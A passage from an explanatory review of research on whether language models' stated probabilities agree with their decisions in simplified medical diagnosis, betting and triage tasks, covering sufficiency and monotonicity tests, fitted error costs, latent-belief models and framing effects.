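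No model chose the side that matched its confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in a majority of cases. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the best bet than if they had never bet. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain this. The direction of each model's bets under the two goals had a correlation of about 85–90%, so the bets weren't random.

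Part of the mismatch could be sensible, because the market's probability is evidence and the prompt described the market as fair. A model that moves part of the way towards the market's probability should bet less but stay on the same side, while one that accepts it completely has no reason to prefer either side. The experiment also depends on the models adopting the goal in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues add that it lacked a formal account of when bets have to match beliefs.

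Pal and colleagues also ran a test similar to the monotonicity test. They told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether the models stuck to confident answers more often than to unconfident ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44, but Gemini scored −0.17 on one set of science questions. In a third test, they gave models some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, and then revealed the rest. They used the probabilities the models assigned to the answers "T" and "F", because the models often refused to write a percentage. Every model except GPT-4o predicted diabetes worse with the extra measurements.

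### Four diagnostic tasks with reference probabilities

Yamin and colleagues paired reported probabilities with decisions in four simplified diagnostic problems, each with a few patient facts, a fixed set of actions and a known outcome.

| Task | Condition to diagnose | Examples of evidence | Basis of the reference probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Moderate or worse structural heart disease | Age, electrocardiogram, heart ultrasound | Over 100,000 encounters at a New York medical centre |
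| Diabetes | Diabetes or prediabetes | Weight, blood pressure, exercise | A US telephone health survey |
| Infant fever | Temperature above a set threshold | Jaundice, lethargy | A paediatric expert's network |
| Infant crying | Colic | Feeding difficulties, swollen abdomen | A paediatric expert's network |

The reference probabilities come from Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network links variables with arrows and has a table for each variable, giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. For example, if 10% of patients have a disease, and a finding appears in 60% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, the chance of disease given the finding is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.18), or 25%. The heart network does the same calculation with 20 variables and 121 arrows, summing over the possible values of any variable the patient description leaves out.

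For heart disease and diabetes, the researchers filled the tables with frequencies from the data and dropped any combination of facts with fewer than 100 people. The two infant networks came from the expert's judgement, and the researchers couldn't release them because of data-sharing restrictions. The "true probability" is therefore based on data in the heart disease and diabetes tasks, but in the infant tasks it is what one expert's network implies.

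Because the researchers knew the probabilities, they could choose heart cases spread roughly evenly from 0 to 100%. This spread helps in studying how actions change with risk, but it means that about half the patients are ill, a much higher share than in a screening clinic. Some cases are also easy because the evidence can include moderate narrowing of the aortic valve, which is itself a structural heart disease.

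The models were GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model got 200 cases per task, and each case was run five times, giving 1,000 reports and 1,000 actions for each of the 16 model-task combinations.

In one conversation, the model read the patient description and gave a probability for "No" and for "Yes". In a separate conversation, it read the same description and was asked whether it could decide if the patient was likely to have the condition, and what it would decide if it had to. A "No" to the first question counted as deferral. Otherwise, the second answer counted as the action.

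This prompt doesn't specify how much harm each kind of error would do. The tests don't need that information, but the word "likely" suggests a 50% cut-off, regardless of the harm from a missed case. The action is closer to naming a diagnosis than to ordering a scan, so a model that passes these tests might still order scans in a way that doesn't fit its probabilities.

### Whether the actions contained extra information

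The first measure of sufficiency is conditional mutual information, which is zero if sufficiency holds and at most 0.69 nats for a yes-or-no outcome.

| | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Infant crying | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Infant fever | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Diabetes | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
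| Average | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

All 16 of the 95% intervals lie above zero, so on this measure, no model's reported probabilities could be a near-rational agent's beliefs on any of the tasks.

The second measure is easier to interpret. The researchers trained one random forest, a program that averages many decision trees, to predict illness from the reported probability alone, and another to predict it from both the probability and the model's action. Adding the action cut the prediction error by about 5 to 6% on average for both GPT-5 settings and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Only 8 of the 16 intervals for this reduction lie wholly above zero.

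These results are hard to reconcile. In the earlier example of 100 patients with a reported risk of 30%, the violation was 0.10 nats out of an uncertainty of 0.61, so learning the action would cut an ideal predictor's log score by 17%. Since the uncertainty can't exceed 0.69 nats, an average violation of 0.10 to 0.13 nats should allow a cut of at least 15 to 19%. For Llama, the cut should be at least 39%. If the forests' error is also a log score, the measured cuts are only about a third as large.

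The measures probably err in different directions. The forest's estimate is likely to be too low, because the forest has to learn the relationship from 200 distinct patients and the gain doesn't include whatever it fails to learn.

The mutual information estimate is likely to be too high because it compares each data point with its three nearest neighbours, many of which are repetitions of the same case. For example, only two patients might get reports of about 40%, one ill and one healthy, and the model might call the first ill and the second healthy all five times. The ten data points would then show a perfect link between action and illness, but this would be a single coincidence between two patients. The forests avoid this problem by keeping all five repetitions of a case together in either the training data or the test data.

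So the 16 intervals above zero are weaker evidence than they look, because an interval shows how much an estimate varies but doesn't correct one that is too high on average. A more convincing comparison would shuffle the actions among patients with similar reports and see what value the method gives when there are no violations to find. The forests' results suggest real but fairly small violations in about half the combinations, with Llama clearly the worst.

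### Why recalibration doesn't help

The researchers recalibrated the reports with isotonic regression and recalculated the first measure. All 16 intervals stayed above zero, and the estimates rose in 15 of the 16 combinations.

Unsurprisingly, the violations remained, since recalibration can't separate patients who were originally given the same probability. But the estimate rose by a suspicious amount, from 0.08 to 0.33 nats for GPT-5 with high reasoning on the heart task. Taken literally, this means the original reports contained at least 0.25 nats of information about illness that recalibration discarded. Isotonic regression should lose very little, because it merges neighbouring reports only when their observed frequencies are equal or in the wrong order. It seems more likely that the estimation method works poorly with the many tied values that recalibration creates, which is another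 reason not to read much into the exact figures.

### Whether the actions moved with the probability

The models did better on monotonicity. Using the index described earlier, which measures how well a model's actions suit an ill patient, Yamin and colleagues found strict monotonicity in 9 of the 16 combinations, weak monotonicity (a margin of zero) in 6, and a violation in 1.

A weak pass can mean very little. For example, a model might never answer "ill". As its reported probability rises, its share of "not ill" answers goes from 10% to 30% and back to 10%, and it defers on everyone else. This is odd, since it rules out illness most often in the middle of the range. But if the unused answer "ill" is given the value 1 and the other two answers are given 0, the model passes because the index is zero in every group and so never falls.

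A model that always defers passes both tests automatically. Even a model that defers on 98 of 100 patients can't show a violation above 0.10 nats, because its actions vary so little. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning may have been close to this on diabetes, where it had the lowest estimate of all. Frequent deferral needn't reflect uncertainty about the patient. Pal and colleagues attributed their models' refusals to give diabetes probabilities to built-in safety mechanisms, and similar training could make a model decline to diagnose anyone. Reporting each model's deferral rate alongside its test results would help.

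Llama's results show how a model can pass one test and fail the other. On infant crying, it had the largest estimated violation of sufficiency, 0.42 nats, yet its "ill" answers didn't become significantly rarer relative to its "not ill" answers as the reported probability rose. To see how this can happen, take the 100 patients with a reported risk of 30%, half of whom the model calls ill. Now add 100 patients with a reported risk of 60%, of whom it calls 80 ill:

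| Reported probability | Ill patients called ill | Healthy patients called ill | All patients called ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25 of 30 | 25 of 70 | 50% |
| 60% | 55 of 60 | 25 of 40 | 80% |

The last column rises from 50% to 80% as the reported probability increases, so monotonicity holds. But sufficiency fails in both rows, because among patients with the same reported probability, the model calls ill patients ill far more often than it calls healthy patients ill.

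Llama's reported probabilities were also less accurate. They were typically off from the reference probabilities by 0.34, compared with about 0.22 for the other three models. If the reference probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that wrote 50% for every patient would typically be off by 0.29. Even a mediocre decision can add information to reports this poor.

### Changing the question

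If reported probabilities reflect a stable belief, they shouldn't depend on the scoring rule the prompt announces. The table shows average differences, in percentage points, from the standard question, taken from the February 2026 version of the study.

| | Repeating the standard question | Announcing squared error | Announcing absolute error | Asking for Bayesian reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
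| GPT-5, minimal | 11 | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-5, high | 9 | 7 | 6 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 | 22 | 22 | 27 |

Announcing a scoring rule changed the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 about as much as asking again did, and changed Llama's about twice as much. These comparisons are approximate because the first column is a standard deviation across repetitions and the others are root-mean-square differences. On diabetes, Llama's repeated answers varied by only 4 points, but the announcement moved them by 25, so averaging more repetitions of one question wouldn't have revealed the problem.

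The other models' answers may have been stable either because the models hold a steady estimate or because they ignore the announced incentive. Absolute error rewards extreme answers, so models that tried to score well would have changed their answers much more under it than under squared error. None did, which suggests that the announced incentive had little effect.

Asking for Bayesian reasoning had more effect, but it moved most models' estimates further from the reference probabilities. The typical distance rose from 0.22 to 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.23 to 0.28 for GPT-5 with high reasoning. For Llama, it fell from 0.34 to 0.28.

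The last check tested whether each model's probabilities were consistent with the law of total probability. Yamin and colleagues found that the models' relative errors were typically much larger than those of a random forest trained on the reference probabilities. No model was consistently best, and models whose decisions fitted their reported probabilities well didn't necessarily have consistent probabilities. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* found similar inconsistency in other kinds of questions. Models were less confident about logically easier questions 31% of the time, and common ways of reducing calibration error didn't fix this.

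This failure matters to a clinician who asks for a probability, gets a test result and asks again.

### How the results changed between versions

The February version has the same four tasks and models and the same mutual information estimates, but its other tests are different. Anyone comparing citations of the study needs to know which version each one refers to.

| | February version | Revised version |
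|---|---|---|
| Prediction test | Predicts the action, with and without the outcome | Predicts the outcome, with and without the action |
| Result | Gains from below zero to 23%, with 12 of 16 intervals above zero | Average gains of 5–6% (15% for Llama), with 8 of 16 intervals above zero |
| Monotonicity test | Compares actions two at a time | Uses one index for all three actions |
| Result | At least one significant violation in 8 of 16 combinations | Violation in 1 of 16 |

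Both prediction tests detect the same relationship, because the action can help predict the outcome only if the outcome helps predict the action. The percentages differ because each test divides the shared information by a different total. In the example with a reported risk of 30%, learning the outcome removes 15% of the uncertainty about the action, and learning the action removes 17% of the uncertainty about illness. The gap can be much bigger when a model nearly always takes the same action. A clinician would want to know whether the recommendation gives information about the patient beyond the reported probability, and the revised test comes closer to measuring that.

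In February, the researchers also repeated the prediction test with all the patient's details included, and 12 of 16 intervals for the gain were still above zero. They took this as inconsistency that the details couldn't explain. But every model should pass when all the evidence is held fixed, so the gains don't count against the models. They must come from the statistical program, which had too few patients to learn how the details affect the action and used the outcome as a shortcut.

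The change in the monotonicity test explains most of the improvement there. In the earlier three-group example, at a probability of 20%, the model answers "not ill" 30% of the time, defers 60% of the time and answers "ill" 10% of the time. At 60%, those rates are 20%, 20% and 60%. Deferrals therefore fall from 67% to 50% of the answers other than "ill", which the February test could count as a violation. But the model is behaving sensibly, and it passes the revised test comfortably, with a margin of 0.3.

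Nine of the ten February comparisons with violations involved deferral. The exception was Llama on diabetes, where the share of "ill" among "ill" and "not ill" answers fell significantly in half of the comparisons between groups. GPT-5 with high reasoning had no violations on any task. The revised test is fairer, so the February figures overstate how often actions move the wrong way.

### Newer evidence

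All four model settings use models from 2025, and newer models may well do better. In the closest follow-up, Smolin and Wilder used tasks that included one on kidney disease and found that capable models' actions typically contain little information about the outcome beyond the inferred belief.

The original experiment raises the question of whether more reasoning brings actions and probabilities closer together. GPT-5's estimated violation was smaller with high reasoning than with minimal reasoning on three tasks, but larger on the diabetes task. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this question directly in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using a simulated grid rather than a clinic. The model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, and the researchers analysed 3,194 of its moves.

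The researchers used the model's internal activations to estimate its beliefs about its position, the key and the door, and used its moves to infer the value it assigned to each position. The belief-action gap is the value lost by making the chosen move instead of the best move under the estimated beliefs. This gap fell from 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning to 0.268 after reasoning.

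Probes of the model's activations identified its exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. The model's moves fit its estimated beliefs better after reasoning, but those beliefs had not become more precise. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then walked into it.

The text of the reasoning strongly influenced the model's probabilities. When Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of 60–67% to the move that went with the borrowed reasoning and 13–17% to the move it had originally made. This result adds to the earlier concern about asking for a probability and an action in separate conversations.

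The belief-action gap is an unreliable measurement because it depends on estimates of the model's values. On unfamiliar positions, the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with about 25% for guessing among four moves. If the inferred values are wrong, a consistent move can look inconsistent. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so some of the fall in the gap may come from the change in the fitted values. Sufficiency and monotonicity avoid this weakness because neither requires estimating the model's values.

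## Experiments that infer beliefs and error costs from many decisions

A decision to test one patient is compatible with many combinations of belief and error costs, but hundreds of decisions narrow them down. If a model starts recommending a test at a reported probability of about 10%, its decisions imply that a missed case is about nine times as bad as a false alarm. Some researchers take the reported probabilities as given and estimate the costs. Others treat the belief as unknown and estimate it from many different answers about the same patient.

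### Fitting costs to decisions

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin and colleagues estimate costs for the same four diagnostic tasks and four model settings as in the experiment on reported probabilities and decisions. The model reports a probability $p$ in one conversation, and in another it answers "ill", answers "not ill" or defers. The loss function assumes that correct answers cost nothing, a false alarm costs $C_{FP}$, a missed case costs $C_{FN}$, and deferral costs $C_D$ whether or not the patient is ill. The expected losses are therefore

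$$L_{\text{ill}}=(1-p)\,C_{FP},\qquad L_{\text{not ill}}=p\,C_{FN},\qquad L_{\text{defer}}=C_D .$$

The choice model is a multinomial logit, the softmax chooser described earlier with losses in place of utilities. The probability of action $a$ is therefore proportional to $e^{-L_a/\tau}$. A computer searches for the three costs that make the observed decisions most probable.

Suppose the fitted costs are 2 for a false alarm, 6 for a missed case and 0.8 for deferral, with $\tau=1$. For a patient with a reported probability of 30%, the expected loss is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for "ill", 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 for "not ill" and 0.8 for deferral. The logit model predicts that the system defers 52% of the time, answers "ill" 29% and answers "not ill" 19%. A system that always minimised its expected loss would defer whenever the reported probability was between 13% and 60%, answer "not ill" below that range and answer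 "ill" above it.

The decisions identify only the ratios of the costs. Doubling all three costs and $\tau$ leaves every choice probability the same, so both versions fit any data equally well. The researchers fix $\tau$ at 1 and report two cost ratios, $C_{FN}/C_{FP}$ and $C_D/C_{FP}$, which are 3 and 0.4 in the example. The overall size of the fitted costs then reflects how consistent the decisions are, not how much weight the model gives to errors.

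Even the ratios can be hard to estimate. Several models deferred on nearly every patient in some tasks, which pushed the implied cost of deferral towards zero. With so few diagnoses, there is very little evidence of how these models would weigh a missed case against a false alarm.

### Fitted costs and self-described costs

Yamin and colleagues tested how well a set of costs describes a model by calculating the action with the lowest expected loss for each patient and counting how often the model took it. They also asked each model for numerical costs, once for the task in general and once for particular patients. The table shows the percentage of decisions that each set of costs matched.

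| | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-described costs, in general | 24.2 | 58.0 | 41.2 | 54.8 |
| Self-described costs, per patient | 28.0 | 57.9 | 32.4 | 60.4 |
| Fitted costs | 82.2 | 74.6 | 73.1 | 61.3 |
| Fitted costs, own probability in the prompt | 86.9 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 85.0 |
| Fitted costs, reference probability in the prompt | 89.8 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 90.6 |
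| Fitted costs, costs stated in the prompt | 77.4 | 77.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 |

For every model, the error costs it described did worse than the costs fitted to its decisions, although Llama's per-patient descriptions came within a percentage point. The models usually overstated how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, relative to what their decisions implied.

This is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it seems, because the prompt asked what the relative costs "should be". A doctor could sincerely say that a missed case should count ten times as much as a false alarm, yet act as if it counted three times as much. The prompt also described deferral as "deferring to further testing", while the decision prompt only asked whether the model could make a decision. Even so, a hospital that relied on one of these models' answers about how it weighs errors would often be wrong about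 what the model does.

A low match percentage can reflect noisy choices as well as badly described costs. In the worked example, a system that followed the fitted logit model exactly would defer on only 52% of patients at 30%, so its match for those patients would be 52%. A high match can also mean very little. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its fitted costs on 98.6% of the diabetes decisions, apparently because it deferred on almost everyone, while its self-described costs matched none of them. Leaving out diabetes lowers its average match with the fitted costs from 82.2% to about 77%.

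### Why supplying a probability changes the implied costs

The match rose to 100% for GPT-5 with high reasoning when the decision prompt included the probability the model had reported in the other conversation. The analysis uses that same probability to predict the decision, so the model no longer has to arrive at the same estimate twice. It only has to apply a consistent cut-off to the number in the prompt, which it evidently can do.

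But the fitted costs changed as well. When the prompt included a probability, the models deferred less often, so the fitted cost of deferral rose relative to that of a false alarm. This happened even when the probability was the model's own, which means better information can't be the whole explanation.

Suppose an AI model reports a 70% probability that a patient is ill and defers, but answers "ill" when the prompt includes that 70%. If a false alarm has a loss of 2, the expected loss of answering "ill" is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 in both cases. The fitted decision model can account for the switch only if the loss from deferring rises from below 0.6 to above it.

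The wording of the decision prompt is a more likely explanation. The prompt asks whether the model can decide if the patient is "likely" to have the condition, and including "70%" in the prompt practically answers that question. The loss function has no term for the model's uncertainty about its own estimate, so hesitation caused by that uncertainty appears as a low loss for deferring.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the fitted costs could predict the benefit of supplying the reference probability. They simulated a system that kept its fitted costs but replaced its own probabilities with the reference ones, and calculated how much its losses would fall. These predicted gains correlated negatively with the actual gains (−0.26), so they were no use as a forecast. When the simulation also used the costs fitted to the decisions made after the prompt, the correlation rose to 0.75. The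 second simulation can't count as a forecast either, because it used the same decisions whose losses it was meant to explain, but it shows that changing both probabilities and costs describes what happened much better than changing probabilities alone.

Altering a model's internal activations can cause a similar spillover. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models factual multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They fitted a logistic choice model and found that GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer at a confidence of about 77%, with a gradual transition around that point. The prompt urged caution, so a different prompt could give a different threshold. They then altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B to raise or lower its confidence, which moved its abstention rate between 7.0% and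 66.5%. About 67% of the effect came through changed confidence, and 26% through a change in how the model turned confidence into a choice.

### Following costs set by the user

If models followed instructions about costs, their default costs would matter less, because a clinic could simply state its own. In the four diagnostic tasks, stating the costs usually moved the implied ratios in the right direction, but by very different amounts. Yamin and colleagues measure progress on a logarithmic scale. With a baseline ratio of $r_0$, a target of $r^*$ and a ratio of $r_1$ after the prompt,

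$$\text{progress}=\frac{\log r_1-\log r_0}{\log r^*-\log r_0}.$$

A move from 2 to 4 when the target is 8 counts as moving 50% of the way. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to move between 80% and 120% of the way to the target, and it moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, it moved the wrong way in 25% of settings and often stopped short. Llama tended to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move the wrong way. Some of these failures may be trivial, because the measure exaggerates small changes when the baseline is already near the target. If the target is 2.2, a move from 2 to 1.9 counts as moving 54% in the wrong direction.

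The simulation predicted the benefit of stating the costs better than the benefit of supplying probabilities. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.56 when the simulation assumed that the model adopted the stated costs exactly, and 0.91 when it used the costs fitted to the model's decisions after the prompt. Most of the shortfall in the first correlation therefore seems to come from models adopting the stated costs imperfectly.

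Newer models did better in the emergency triage study. Yamin and colleagues stated seven cost ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, and estimated the ratio implied by each model's referrals. For GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering, the implied ratio stayed close to the stated one over most of the range. This was also true of GPT-5.4 with minimal reasoning. For Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the implied ratio always shifted in the right direction but by too little, especially at the extremes. For GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models without reasoning, it barely changed. Stating a probability threshold instead of costs gave similar results.

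In that study, a model's own probabilities and a single fitted threshold generally accounted for 80–100% of its decisions. This is higher than most of the matches in the four diagnostic tasks, but triage offered only two actions, with no option to defer, so a decision had one fewer way to depart from the rule.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stated penalty for a wrong answer had almost no effect on whether models chose to answer. The models could answer a question, gaining 1 point if right and losing $\lambda$ points if wrong, or abstain for 0. Answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 91% for a penalty of 10. The models kept answering nearly every question as the penalty rose to 100. On the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, when the penalty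 was 10 or more, GPT-5-mini made the choice with the higher expected score, given its stated confidence, only 26% of the time.

Applying the threshold externally to GPT-5-mini's stated confidence raised its average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved, but all still scored below zero, the score for never answering. An external threshold can fix a model's failure to act on its confidence, but not its overconfidence.

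The contrast with triage may arise because the cautious action there, referring a patient, is an ordinary answer. Abstaining leaves a question unanswered, and much of a model's training rewards answering. The two studies also used different models, so it's hard to be sure.

Training can improve how models apply costs. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on cases from 20 datasets, including medical ones. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had written in the same response. Mentioning payoffs in the prompt also shifted the probabilities by much more than sampling noise. The researchers then trained the models on worked calculations that used each model's own probability to find the lowest-cost action. Afterwards, the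 three most accurate models misapplied the costs on fewer than 2% of items in familiar formats. They made more mistakes when the costs appeared in a type of format not used in training, and some then did worse than they had with ordinary step-by-step prompting.

The same study removed one or both costs from half of the prompts. Without training or step-by-step reasoning, the models correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11–43% of cases. Answering "nothing is missing" every time would have scored 50%.

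### One belief behind sixteen answers

All of these methods treat a written number as the model's belief. Smolin and Wilder instead treat the belief as an unknown quantity $z$, between 0 and 1, that influences every answer the model gives about a case. They tested nine models in three domains: screening for chronic kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each domain had 500 cases, and each model answered 16 prompts about every case in separate conversations.

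For kidney disease, the prompts gave a profile from a US health survey, including age, blood pressure history, diabetes and weight. Three prompts asked how likely the disease was, one as a number, one as a choice of five probability ranges, and one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, usually with a stated threshold, set of costs or bet.

The model for a yes-or-no decision is

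$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{1-\Pr(\text{yes})}=\alpha+\beta\,\ln\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta>0 .$$

Each decision prompt has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Because $\beta$ must be positive, a stronger belief in illness always makes "yes" more likely. The decision threshold is the belief at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, which is $1/(1+e^{\alpha/\beta})$. With $\alpha=2.2$ and $\beta=2$, the threshold is 25%. A model with these values would answer "yes" for 10% of patients when its belief in illness is 10%, and for 90% of patients when its belief is 50%. A larger $\beta$ makes the change from "no" to "yes" more abrupt as belief rises.

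The written probability varies randomly around the latent belief $z$, and its average is assumed to equal $z$. This assumption sets the scale of the latent belief. Without it, the data could show how patients rank by the risk a model assigns them, but not whether the belief about a given patient is 10% or 30%.

The researchers estimated these relationships on one set of cases and tested them on another. For each new case, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. For example, if a model wrote 12%, chose the range around 10% and called the disease "somewhat unlikely", the inferred belief would be near 12%, and the researchers would use the fitted relationships to predict the model's decisions from that belief.

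They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. For yes-or-no decisions, this is the AUROC. Concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 for highly capable models and much lower for weaker ones. Allowing two latent quantities or more flexible curves did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the predictions also worked for kinds of instruction and whole domains that were not used in the fitting.

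For the best models, a single written probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together, measured as concordance above the 0.5 expected from guessing. For example, if the other answers gave a concordance of 0.92 and the number alone gave 0.88, the share would be 0.38/0.42, or 90%. This supports asking for just one number, at least with a capable model.

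Part of the coherence may come from the prompts, which asked for reasoning before each answer. A capable model can write down an estimate while reasoning and then compare it with the stated threshold. This behaviour is still consistent, but it might not carry over to recommendations that a model makes without first estimating the probability.

### Matched thresholds and framing effects

Twelve of the decision prompts came in matched sets of three. One version stated a probability threshold. Another said that a missed case cost $r$ times as much as a false alarm. The third offered a bet that gained $r$ points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point if not. The bet has a positive expected value when $pr>1-p$, so all three versions call for the same choice:

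$$p>\frac{1}{r+1}.$$

| Stated threshold | Missed case costs, relative to a false alarm | Gain on the bet, for a stake of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 times | 2 points |
| 20% | 4 times | 4 points |
| 10% | 9 times | 9 points |
| 5% | 19 times | 19 points |

A framing effect is a change in the decision when only the description of the problem changes. Smolin and Wilder compared the fitted thresholds with the stated ones for three representative models. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, came closest to the stated thresholds, and its thresholds differed little between the three versions of the problem. Qwen3 32B was further off and Gemma 3 4B further still, and their thresholds depended on the version. Models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action in another version. The researchers note that risk aversion could justify some of this difference.

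Other kinds of framing may have more persistent effects. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) described the same risky choice in terms of gains or losses and let the models read up to four information cards before choosing. In the balanced comparison, the gap in choices between the two descriptions fell within 10 percentage points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit. Ten combinations showed an effect and 6 were inconclusive. Gain and loss wordings appeal to different intuitions, while the kidney prompts mostly test whether a model can convert odds and costs into the same threshold, which is closer to arithmetic.

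A model can therefore report informative probabilities and still fail to apply the threshold it was given. Suppose it is told to screen patients at 20% or above, and it reports 3%, 8%, 15%, 25% and 40% for five patients. If it screens everyone except the patient at 3%, its reports predict its decisions perfectly, with a concordance of 1, but screening the patients at 8% and 15% violates the instruction.

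The two main studies are easier to reconcile because high concordance requires only that decisions follow the order of the beliefs, whereas following stated costs requires the cut-off to be in the right place. The weaker models in both studies tended to get the direction right but the amount wrong. Two other differences favour Smolin and Wilder's result. Their best models are newer, and their prompts did not include the option to defer, for which the fitted costs in the four diagnostic tasks were least stable.

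### Variation between rounds of reasoning

The latent-belief model assigns one belief to each case, but an AI model can reach different conclusions when it reasons about the same case more than once. As noted earlier, about half of the variation within a case came from differences between rounds of reasoning, but that finding is based on two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and 30 cases per domain.

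This affects how researchers should average reports. Suppose the reports on one patient have a standard deviation of 10 points, or a variance of 100, of which 50 comes from the reasoning and 50 from the final answer. The average of 25 reports that follow the same reasoning has a variance of 50 + 50/25 = 52, or a standard deviation of about 7 points, while the average of 25 reports that each follow fresh reasoning has a variance of 100/25 = 4, or a standard deviation of 2 points. Repeating only the final question can therefore make an estimate look much more precise than it is.

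The researchers also tested whether answers given after one round of reasoning could predict answers given after another. The predictions were usually informative, but evidence from the same round generally worked better, sometimes much better. A model's belief therefore stays largely, but not entirely, the same across conversations.

### What depends on the choice model

Unlike the tests of sufficiency and monotonicity, the fitted costs and thresholds depend on a particular choice model, and errors in the reported probabilities directly affect them. When Yamin and colleagues added random noise that changed the reported probabilities by about 10% on average, the typical implied cost ratio changed by at most 2.5%. Averaging five reports per patient changed it by less than 2%.

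These checks account for random errors, which largely cancel out over many patients, but not for a consistent bias. Suppose a model acts on its real estimates, weighs a missed case three times as heavily as a false alarm, and cannot defer. It will answer "ill" when its estimate is above 25%. If it always writes half of its real estimate, the cut-off will appear to be 12.5%, and the model will seem to weigh a missed case seven times as heavily as a false alarm. The latent-belief model has the same weakness because the written probability sets its scale. A model that seems to ignore a 20% threshold might be applying it correctly to an estimate it misreports.

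The loss function also gives every patient the same costs. If a model treats frail patients differently, as in the earlier example, the fitted costs are a compromise that may not match the costs it applies to any patient. The loss function also gives deferral the same cost for ill and healthy patients, although a delay is usually worse for someone who is ill.

The logit also assumes that the odds of "ill" against "not ill" don't depend on how attractive deferral is. But the prompt contained two questions, whether the model could decide and what it would decide if it had to. A model might answer the first out of a trained reluctance to diagnose and the second from the evidence. A two-stage choice model could represent this, and might give different estimates of the error costs.

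*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models made coherent choices between investment portfolios but often weighted identical portfolios differently when their labels or positions changed. The kidney prompts list screening, or accepting the bet, as option A. If a model favours whichever option is listed as A, the fitted decision threshold will be lower for reasons unrelated to kidney disease. Swapping the options in half of the prompts would separate this preference from the model's decision threshold.

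## Experiments in which evidence arrives step by step

In the experiments so far, each prompt contained everything the model would learn about the patient. A clinician usually starts with a complaint and a few facts, and must decide after each new finding whether to commit to a diagnosis or wait for more. Some of the one-shot tasks let the model defer, but gave it no further evidence if it did.

The probability of disease doesn't settle this choice by itself. Let $p$ be the current probability, $p'$ the probability after the next finding, $L(p)$ the expected cost of the best action at $p$, and $c$ the cost of the delay. Waiting is better when

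$$c+\mathbb{E}[L(p')]<L(p).$$

A system can report perfect probabilities and still commit to a decision at the wrong time. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of disease, and leaving the disease untreated does 9 units of harm while needless treatment does 1, so treatment is the better choice when the chance of disease is above 10%. Treating now has an expected harm of 0.7. If the next result is from a blood test that is positive in 60% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, the probability will become 56% or 18%. The doctor would treat either way, so there is no reason to wait. If it is from a scan that is positive in 95% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones, the probability will become 89% or 2%, and the doctor would not treat after a negative result. The scan reduces the expected harm to 0.17, so waiting for it is better if the delay does less than 0.53 units of harm.

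### A benchmark for the timing of a diagnosis

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, test the timing of a model's diagnosis separately from its accuracy. Their benchmark, MedEVM, turns 1,050 published case reports into sequences of short findings, about 26 per case. The model sees ten candidate diagnoses at the start and then gets one finding at a time. After each finding, it either waits or gives a diagnosis, which ends the case. Its instructions are to answer as soon as the evidence rules out the other nine.

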